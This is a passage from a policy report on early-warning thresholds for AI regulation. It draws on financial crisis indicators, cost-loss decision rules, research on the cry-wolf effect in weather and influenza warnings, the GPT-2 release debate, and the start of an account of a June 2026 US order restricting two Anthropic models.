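If a missed event and a false alarm are equally bad, the hypothetical regulator should ignore its indicator, because using it leads to 21 errors (2 missed events and 19 false alarms), while never acting leads to 10 missed events. The indicator becomes worth using when a missed event is at least 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed event is more than about 85 times as bad, the regulator should act every month without waiting for a warning.

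Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that Sarlin's version isn't robust to small changes in the preference parameter and is hard to use for policy. The invented regulator shows why they might worry. Few ministers could say whether they consider a missed event 49 or 99 times as bad as a false alarm, yet the indicator is useful at the first ratio (μ = 0.98) and useless at the second (μ = 0.99).

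But the simpler version avoids the difficulty only by leaving the ratio unstated. For AI, people disagree mainly about how much worse a disaster would be than an unnecessary restriction, so it seems better to state the ratio explicitly.

### From the credit gap to a banking rule

The credit-to-GDP gap has had more influence on policy than most early-warning indicators. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that national authorities can require their banks to hold when lending grows too fast. Banks can draw on it to absorb losses in a crisis.

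The Committee wanted a common starting point for these decisions and chose the credit gap. Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula. With a gap of 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. Between 2 and 10 points, it is

buffer (%) = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625,

so a gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25% of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk. Above 10 points, the suggestion is 2.5%, though the authority can go higher.

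This is close to an if-then rule, but the response grows with the indicator, whereas in most AI proposals it takes effect all at once. A gradual response reduces the effect of small measurement errors. If the true gap is 6 points and the authority measures 7, the suggested buffer is only 0.31 percentage points too high. With a single threshold at 6.5, the same error would trigger the full response.

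However, the measurement errors can be large. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) compared the American gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later from the full record. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the credit and GDP figures, because an economist can't tell from the latest few points whether a rise in credit is a departure from the trend or the start of a new one. Edge and Meisenzahl also found that authorities relying on the gap could have wrongly cut off a large volume of lending.

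AI forecasters have the same difficulty with the recent break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Only later models will show whether it is a new trend or a one-time catch-up, and a regulator may have to decide whether to act before those models exist.

In *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the Basel Committee warned that the guide based on this gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". It told authorities to use judgement and explain their decisions, for example when the gap had grown only because GDP had fallen. The current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps this approach.

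In practice, judgement has largely replaced the formula. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied buffer decisions across Europe since 2014 and found that authorities neither follow the Basel guide nor rely on the other variables that a European risk board recommends. This may be sensible, because the gap changes so much in hindsight. But supporters of if-then rules want them to settle the argument in advance, and a rule can't do that if officials can set it aside whenever they disagree with it.

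The gap still has defenders. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but calls the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, Drehmann and Juselius (2013) found that the gap and the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing their debts consistently beat other indicators.

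Two features of the buffer would suit AI rules whichever indicator regulators use. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead so that banks have time to raise capital, but a reduction takes effect at once. Authorities may also keep a modest buffer in normal times, so that they can release it after a shock that no credit indicator could have predicted. A comparable AI policy would always require some safeguards and add stronger ones after a warning.

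### What the indicators missed in 2008

An indicator that fits past crises may fail on the next one. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested this with data from 107 countries. They used the 2008 changes in each country's GDP, stock market, exchange rate and credit rating to estimate how badly the crisis hit it. Then they tried to explain the differences between countries using more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including house prices, bank regulation, credit growth and foreign reserves.

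Only one of them, the size of the rise in share prices before the crisis, was a robust predictor. The result was discouraging because the test was easier than real forecasting. Rose and Spiegel already knew when the crisis had happened and only had to explain which countries it hit hardest. In a 2011 update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, they tried other measures and samples and again found few clear, reliable indicators.

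They suggest three explanations. The causes may have differed between countries, a global shock may have hit countries in ways unrelated to their weaknesses, or the crisis may have spread from one country to others, a possibility their model left out.

The test also couldn't detect a warning that was the same for every country. One of the two best indicators in Alessi and Detken's study was a *global* credit gap, which gave persistent warnings between 2005 and 2007. An indicator like that might help predict when a crisis will come without explaining why Iceland suffered more than China. The study's other top indicator, a global measure of the money supply, gave no such warning, so a policymaker in 2006 would have had conflicting readings from two indicators with good records.

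Alessi, Detken and Oprică write in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* that most economists remain unconvinced by early-warning models, because the first generation reportedly did badly on crises outside the data used to build them. AI regulators should expect at least as much trouble, because banks in 2006 were recognisably the same kind of business as in 1990, whereas the AI models of 2026 can do things that those of 2023 could not.

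### Choosing the threshold before seeing the data

Economists usually set a threshold for action by estimating the probability of a crisis in each period, then searching past data for the probability threshold that would have given the smallest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) argue in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* that economists should instead derive the threshold from the policymaker's preferences alone.

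Suppose a crisis has probability p, and a policymaker gives a weight of μ to missing a crisis and 1 − μ to a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected loss of μp, and issuing a warning has an expected loss of (1 − μ)(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 1 − μ. A policymaker who thinks a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm has a μ of 0.8 and should act when the probability exceeds 20%, whatever happened in past crises.

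Thresholds fitted to past data move around this value for no good reason. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) re-estimated a model of financial crises for every quarter from 2005 to 2009 in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, an earlier version of the study. With μ fixed at 0.8, the fitted threshold varied between about 13% and 28%. A country with an unchanged 20% risk could have gone from a warning to no warning only because the threshold moved. They also showed that the process fits noise. When they simulated crises unrelated to the indicators, the usefulness measure was still positive, at 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.0018 with 10,000.

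Fixing thresholds in advance improves performance modestly. On new data from the same crisis model, fixed thresholds raised usefulness by an average of 3% of the maximum possible for policymakers with a μ of 0.7 or more. In simulations, they beat fitted thresholds only slightly more than half the time, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In the published version, the claim is only that performance is "similar or better". The stronger argument for fixed thresholds is that a warning then always means the estimated risk has risen.

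For the worst AI harms, regulators have to base the threshold on preferences, because they can't fit one to disasters that haven't happened. They could fit one to smaller events such as cyberattacks, but it would reflect the harm those events cause, not the harm a pandemic would cause.

The method needs a probability, and Sarlin and von Schweinitz's proof assumes that the probabilities are unbiased. Economists can check this assumption against past crises, but AI forecasters mostly can't. The method therefore removes one problem but not the one Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, which is whether anyone can justify the probability of an AI catastrophe. It does separate two questions that people often confuse: how likely the harm is, which forecasters can debate, and how much risk to accept, which elected politicians can decide.

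### Comparing the cost of acting with the loss

Politicians may find it easier to think about money and lives than about μ. The threshold can also come directly from four quantities:

- p is the probability of the harmful event in the coming period;
- L is the loss if it happens;
- e is the share of that loss that acting now would prevent;
- C is the cost of acting, which the regulator pays whether or not the event would have happened.

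If the regulator does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C and the expected loss falls to (1 − e)pL. Acting is better when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL, which simplifies to p × e × L > C.

The threshold for p is therefore C ÷ (e × L).

A measure that costs $2 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 2%. If such losses happen in 1% of periods, 10 of every 1,000 periods would have a loss and 990 would not. An indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% would give 8 hits and 198 false alarms, so the probability of a loss after an alarm would be 8 in 206, or 3.9%. The 794 periods without an alarm would include 2 losses, a probability of 0.25%.

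The regulator should act after an alarm, because 3.9% is above the threshold, and not otherwise. Yet about 25 out of every 26 alarms would be false. The totals show why acting is still right:

| Policy over 1,000 periods | Cost of acting | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never act** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always act** | $2,000 billion | $1,000 billion | −$1,000 billion |
| **Act after an alarm** | $412 billion | $800 billion | $388 billion |

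Requiring a warning to be right more often than wrong sets the threshold at 50%, which would make sense here only if acting cost $50 billion instead of $2 billion. Even if most AI warnings are false, that alone is not a reason to ignore them. A critic would also need to show that acting on the false ones costs too much.

This rule agrees with Sarlin and von Schweinitz's. Missing an event costs $100 billion in preventable losses but saves the $2 billion cost of acting, for a net cost of $98 billion. A false alarm costs $2 billion. A miss is therefore 49 times as costly as a false alarm, which makes μ 0.98 and the threshold 1 − 0.98, or 2%.

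### When people disagree about the numbers

The weakest input is L. If it were ten times lower or higher in the same example, the regulator's decision would change completely:

| Loss (L) | Threshold | After an alarm (3.9%) | Without an alarm (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$20 billion** | 20% | Wait | Wait |
| **$200 billion** | 2% | Act | Wait |
| **$2 trillion** | 0.2% | Act | Act |

The indicator affects the decision only if L is between about $100 billion and $1.6 trillion. If L is lower, the regulator should never take the measure, and if it is higher, the regulator should keep the measure in place permanently. Two people who agree on all the evidence about AI capabilities can still disagree about whether to act if they estimate L differently, and a better capability test won't resolve that disagreement.

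Estimates for other disasters show how far L can vary, even when the physical effects are known. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated in 2006 that a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack on New York could cause $778 billion in insured losses (Insurance Journal, *Actuaries to White House*, 2006). In a US government exercise, the estimated losses from an attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion.

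The rule works poorly for human extinction. Any finite value assigned to extinction would be so large that the threshold would fall to a tiny probability, perhaps one in a million, which no forecaster can distinguish from zero. The rule would then justify almost any restriction, including many that contradict each other. It is more useful for disasters that are large but bounded. For extinction, regulators will probably have to rely on arguments about how it could happen and which measures would make it less likely.

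People also disagree about C. Compliance spending is only a small part of C if a restriction delays a medical discovery or stops defenders from finding software flaws. If the measure that costs $2 billion also delayed $6 billion worth of benefits, the threshold would rise to 8% and the alarm would no longer justify the measure. C also includes any loss of public trust after repeated false alarms. Companies know the most about C and would rather avoid restrictions, so they will tend to overstate it.

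e depends on what everyone else does. If attackers can switch to an open-weight model, restricting one company might prevent only a tenth of the loss, and the threshold would be 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions provide a delay of a few months at most, which means e is small. Using the delay to repair software or stockpile vaccines would raise e.

Each measure has its own threshold for action because C and e differ between measures. The figures below are invented, with L still at $200 billion.

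| Measure | Cost (C) | Share prevented (e) | Threshold | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory reporting of test results** | $20 million | 10% | 0.1% | All the time |
| **Temporary hold on a release** | $2 billion | 50% | 2% | After an alarm |
| **Permanent ban** | $60 billion | 90% | 33% | Only with much stronger evidence |

The ban prevents the most harm but has by far the highest threshold, mainly because it can't be undone. If a temporary hold turns out to be a mistake, the regulator can lift it and stop the losses, which would keep growing under a permanent ban. A hold also gives testers time to improve the estimate of p, so a regulator can use it when the evidence doesn't yet support anything stronger. But temporary measures don't always end, and if officials rarely lift them, C should include the losses from the extra months or years.

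When regulators wait to act, they sometimes can't undo the result. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but a company that offers the same model only through its own servers can withdraw it within hours. Regulators should therefore set a lower threshold for delaying an open-weight release than for delaying a hosted one, if the danger and the downsides of delay are the same.

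### Pricing disasters that have never happened

To get better estimates of the losses, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors proposed in August 2026 that the US government handle insurance for AI catastrophes as it already does for terrorism (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government pay most of the losses above a certain level.

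Since 2016 the programme has included an annual "data call", which works as follows:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office invents an attack and describes it in detail, down to the coordinates.
2. Insurers estimate what they would have to pay out for property damage, lost business and injured workers. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.
3. A contractor combines the answers and sends the Treasury anonymised totals, including the government's own share.

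In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. An AI version would replace the hijacked plane with, say, a model that disables hospital computers across several states. More than 700 insurers took part in the programme in 2017, by one estimate, and the response rate has been at least 90%. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

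Carpenter and his co-authors expect the exercise to calm some fears as well as raise others, because underwriters must put a number on each step of a story and can give less weight to implausible ones. They also think a detailed scenario helps planners see what would limit the damage. The data call could therefore improve estimates of e as well as L.

It would not supply p. Insurers estimate what a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, the theory behind the proposal, go further and want underwriters to estimate both. They model total losses over time as

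X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected total is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss, and for a rare event in a single period this is roughly pL.

The paper mainly addresses analysts' failure to account for events nobody has thought of. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. An estimate based only on past events gives the last two groups a probability of zero. Each new scenario moves an event from the third group into the second, where someone can put a price on it. The paper recommends keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is.

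Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, which would make it far larger than anything in the terrorism exercise. But they argue that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI helped create it, so existing methods would cover part of the problem. They also note that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet there is now a thriving market for terrorism insurance.

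However, that market depends on the government covering the largest losses, so its prices reveal little about the extreme cases that matter most for AI. Insurers are already pulling back from AI, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Anthropic disclosed in its filing to go public that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insured losses also leave out much of what a government should count, such as the deaths of people without policies.

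Even a rough estimate of L would be worth the few million dollars a year it would cost. In the example above, a regulator who knows only that L is between $20 billion and $2 trillion can't tell whether to take the measure permanently, only after an alarm, or not at all. If insurers could narrow the range to between $150 billion and $1 trillion, the regulator would know to act after an alarm, because that is the right choice for every value in that range.

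## Whether false alarms destroy trust in later warnings

Acting after every alarm can be worthwhile even when 25 alarms in 26 are false, but that calculation assumes people respond to the two-hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. The **cry-wolf effect** is a fall in people's response to warnings after earlier false alarms. If this effect is strong, a regulator that warns early and often may be ignored when the danger arrives. Weather forecasters have worried about this for decades, and they issue enough warnings for researchers to test whether it happens.

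### Tornado warnings

The share of tornado warnings that turn out to be false alarms varies across the US. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in casualties from 1986 to 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between one area and the average), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

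That is a large effect, if false alarms caused it. The study measured deaths and injuries, so it could not show whether people had ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can only adjust for the differences it includes.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed about 800 people whose counties had been under a tornado warning in the past month and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. The published coefficients imply that raising the ratio by 10 percentage points lowers the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. If 70% of people act in one county, about 66% would act in a similar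 county with a ratio 10 points higher.

Those people had hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The ratings also didn't predict who took action. If false alarms worked by making people think the warnings were unreliable, people who gave higher ratings should have been less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result.

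*Cry Wolf Effect*, a larger study by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. They guessed that about 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the average for their counties was about 87%. By a rough calculation from one pair of surveys, a share 10 points higher could have changed the odds of acting by anything from −3% to +15%. The 18% fall in the earlier study is outside that range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies covered different regions and asked about different events.

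People in the southeastern surveys mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful when a tornado did not appear. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% said it made them more critical. These answers are weak evidence of how people will act when the next warning comes.

Missed tornadoes damage trust as well. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found in a regional survey that people who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter. A forecaster therefore can't protect its credibility just by warning less.

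US forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his earlier study with Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties about equally, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

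### Salting the roads

An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing different places by randomly assigning who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salting.

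*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports detailed results for 354 participants recruited from psychology courses. A compliance score of 1 means that people followed the advice no more closely than others who never saw it.

| Computer recommends salt at | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
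| **20%** | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| **30%** | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| **40%** | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The group with the most false alarms trusted the advice least and complied less than the two middle groups, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But the group with the fewest false alarms ignored the advice, probably because it failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes. Yet that group gave the highest trust rating, so a regulator shouldn't rely on opinion polls to find out whether its warnings work.

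Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms slightly but had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality among participants who saw only the advice. Showing the probability of a freeze alongside the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and closed about 45% of the gap between participants' decisions and the best possible ones. It also raised trust, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

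The experiment compared false alarm ratios only between 53% and 68%, so it doesn't show what would happen at 20% or 95%. Its participants also had only a few dollars at stake.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) tested a wider gap in false alarm rates. They asked people in the UK how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather in each of ten simulated seasons. By design, about 28% of warnings were false in the accurate forecasting system and about 57% in the one prone to false alarms. People who had used the system prone to false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. People who had used a system prone to missed alarms paid more, whether or not they had received a warning.

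Both effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. People who had seen many false alarms still paid more for protection when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather. The cry-wolf effect in these experiments was therefore real but fairly weak, at least when people were told how likely the danger was.

### How the best threshold changes

If false alarms do make people respond less, the simple cost-loss rule sets the threshold too low. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses Aesop's fable to show why. Suppose six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, whenever they run to help the shepherd boy, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost of responding (C) is $60 and the loss (L) is $600, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false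 alarms.

Now suppose only a share q of the villagers respond. If the probability of a wolf is p, the expected loss is pL when the boy stays silent and qC + (1 − q)pL when he shouts. Shouting is still better whenever p is above C/L, whatever the value of q. A low response rate is therefore not by itself a reason to shout less. The threshold changes only if shouting now makes villagers less likely to respond later.

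In their simplest model, Roulston and Smith assume that the response rate equals the threshold. If the boy shouts at a 10% chance of a wolf, 10% of villagers come, and if he waits for a 60% chance, 60% come. They also assume that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. With a threshold of w and a cost-loss ratio of c, the expected cost as a share of L is

½ + cw(1 − w) − ½w(1 − w²).

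For the village, this gives:

| Threshold | Villagers who respond | Expected cost per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | All, whatever happened before | $57 |
| **10%** | 10% | $276 |
| **59%** | 59% | $199 |
| **Never shout** | None | $300 |

The boy does best if he cries wolf only when a wolf is more likely than not, but the village still does much worse than if everyone always came. If responding costs almost nothing compared with the loss, he should call when the probability of a wolf reaches about 58%. Britain's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify with the simple cost-loss rule. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, notes that real warning thresholds make sense only if the cry-wolf effect exists, and that its existence is still debatable.

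The model's villagers are much less forgiving than the people in the experiments. Roulston and Smith also tried milder versions. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and fairly tolerant listeners, the best threshold was about 30%, which cut the expected cost by more than half. But raising the threshold saved less than 5% when listeners were very intolerant and high-probability forecasts were rare, because such listeners respond only to near-certain forecasts.

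The worst AI harms probably belong in that last category. A regulator that protected its credibility by waiting for a 60% forecast of catastrophe might never get one, or might get it too late to act. A higher threshold makes more sense for more common harms, such as cyberattacks, where some forecasts will be fairly confident.

Some people also ignore warnings for good reasons. Suppose a wolf would harm the shepherd 100 times as much as a false alarm would, but would harm his neighbours only ten times as much. He should want help at a 1% chance of a wolf, and they should want to stay in bed until the chance reaches 10%. If they learn that he shouts at 1%, they can sensibly ignore him. An AI company that bears most of the cost of a restriction and little of the harm is in a similar position. A regulator can compel the company to comply, but the regulator still depends on politicians to leave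 its powers in place.

### Two influenza warnings

Public health is a closer comparison to AI regulation because health officials have acted on a forecast at great expense and then faced a public inquiry.

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died from a type of influenza normally found in pigs. Tests suggested that more than 200 recruits had caught it. Scientists thought the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity. They didn't know whether it would spread beyond the base, and it never did.

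In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

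Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the episode for the government in 1978. They criticised experts' overconfidence in theories based on thin evidence, and thought the government had made more decisions in March than it needed to. It could have ordered the vaccine at once and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. A 2% chance of a pandemic might well justify making a vaccine, which can be stored, without justifying 40 million injections.

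The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The effect on public trust is harder to establish because there are few good measurements from before and after. The false alarm also came with a harmful vaccine, so either could have caused any loss of trust.

The feared pandemic did arrive in the spring of 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. Early reports from Mexico suggested it could be very deadly. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths. Its criteria were based on how far a virus had spread, regardless of how many people it killed. WHO's director-general described the severity as moderate, but many people paid attention only to the word "pandemic".

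Governments bought far more vaccine than people wanted. France ordered 94 million doses for about 65 million people, and fewer than one in ten of them were vaccinated. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO and others of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. An independent committee chaired by Fineberg, who had also reviewed the 1976 programme, reported to WHO in 2011. It found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but it criticised WHO for lacking a clear measure of severity and for keeping secret the names of the experts who had advised it.

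In French national health surveys, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to nearly 40% in 2010, then fell to about 25% by 2014. The rise was much larger than any change in the tornado studies, though the French also complained about the vaccine's safety and how the government ran the campaign.

By this report's definition, the 2009 declaration was a hit because a pandemic followed. Laboratory tests confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people worldwide in its first year. Many people still remember the declaration as a false alarm because the pandemic was milder than they had expected. An AI warning stating only that a model has crossed a threshold could lose trust in the same way, even if some harm follows.

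### Why people stay silent

Fear of blame can keep people from giving a warning at all. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants in total and found that people are reluctant to warn about large but unlikely risks. They expect others to call them alarmist and to blame them for wasted resources if nothing happens. The pattern appeared for natural, technological and financial risks, in American and Chinese samples, and among local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers.

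People were more reluctant to give a warning when they would be the only one giving it and when they had no objective evidence for the risk. Both conditions are common in AI. Someone inside a company may be the first to notice a dangerous behaviour, and the evidence on loss of control is still largely theoretical. Regulators therefore shouldn't take experts' silence as a sign that the experts see no danger.

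The bias doesn't affect everyone equally. If Karpf is right that warnings help Anthropic commercially, its executives have a reason to speak up that a junior employee or a local official lacks. Regulators may hear too much from people who profit from a warning and too little from people who would only be blamed for it.

Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts give warnings anonymously. This would remove much of the personal risk, but it would hide who has a financial interest and who has been right before. Someone would have to keep that information privately so that others could judge how much weight an anonymous warning deserves.

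### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

The best-known "false alarm" in AI dates from 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a much smaller version. Its policy director, Jack Clark, cited concerns that people could use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". He called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, and released the full model that November.

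Headlines presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. A 2019 opinion piece in The Next Web blamed journalists for writing misleading headlines and OpenAI for sending them an email that mixed news about one model with worries about text generators in general. OpenAI representatives later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe. AI researchers were annoyed too. One complained that journalists had seen results from the large model before researchers did, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could spread fake news.

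OpenAI did not predict a specific harm by a specific date, so its announcement was not a false alarm in the sense used for tornado warnings. The concern was also reasonable, since political campaigns later used AI to produce propaganda. But people remember the headline, and OpenAI's careful wording did little to protect the company.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in late 2024 that there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were discounting the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

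A writer who supports AI safety tried to check both claims. The writer found a Victorian fear that rail travel caused madness and well-founded fears of electrocution, but no serious argument that trains or electricity would end the world. For AI, the writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The Twitter request was a weak test because fewer than 10,000 people saw it, and many of them were probably sympathetic to AI safety.

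The search did find proposals that look excessive in hindsight. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ operations, a level that openly available models had already passed. Asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster, but people who hear several such requests may confuse the two.

Another possible explanation for the lack of failed predictions is that many warnings are too vague to be proven wrong. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his prediction wrong until 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, has repeatedly refused to give dates. That may honestly reflect what he knows, but it means others cannot check his record.

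Some advocates also worry about early alarms. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others rightly dismiss the alarm, then find it hard to take the same concern seriously when the technology improves.

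The claim that false alarms destroy trust in later warnings rests on a few examples. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models despite seven years of jokes about the alarm over GPT-2, so earlier alarms had not made officials ignore every later one. False alarms may still damage trust in warnings about concerns like AI consciousness, where no test could show officials that the situation had changed.

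### Wrong, badly calibrated or dishonest

The charge of crying wolf combines three accusations that call for different evidence.

The first is that the warner was wrong, in that the event didn't happen. A severe enough disaster is worth warning about even at a probability of 1%, so a warner who estimates probabilities perfectly could still be wrong 99 times out of 100. Some AI safety researchers therefore object to the idea that anyone gets only one chance to raise an alarm. A successful warning can also look like a false one. Programmers spent years fixing the "Y2K" date bug before 1 January 2000, and when few computers failed, many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

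The second accusation is poor calibration, meaning that the warner's stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy's neighbours call him an alarmist when no wolf appears, although he had given only a 5% chance of one. One quiet day is almost no evidence about whether he was right to say 5%, but a long series of quiet days is stronger evidence.

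| Warnings in a row with no event | Chance of this if each warning is truly 5% | Chance of this if each warning is truly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 95% | 50% |
| **5** | 77% | 3% |
| **20** | 36% | 0.0001% |
| **59** | 5% | Practically zero |

If someone gives a 50% chance of disaster five times and no disaster happens, they have probably exaggerated. But 20 warnings of a 5% chance, with no disaster, give us little reason to doubt the person who made them, so a real alarmist could go undetected for a long time by giving low probabilities. Critics can partly address this by also judging the person's forecasts of more common events, such as the number of cyberattacks next quarter.

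The third accusation is dishonesty, as with Aesop's boy, who knew he had seen no wolf. The outcome can't settle this either, because a liar may be right by luck and a sincere person may be mistaken. Comparing what warners say in public with what they say in private and do with their own money gives better evidence. Karpf's point about the timing of Anthropic's share sale is evidence of this kind.

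Listeners seem to care about these differences. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, some described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course, while others described an avoidable mistake or even a lie. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are harder to explain, and people tend to act less over time on warnings about hazards with a high false alarm ratio.

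## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models because of what officials thought people could do with them, although nobody had reported a serious harm from either model.

### From release to withdrawal and back

- **2 June.** In an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Donald Trump gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer such models for government testing for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.
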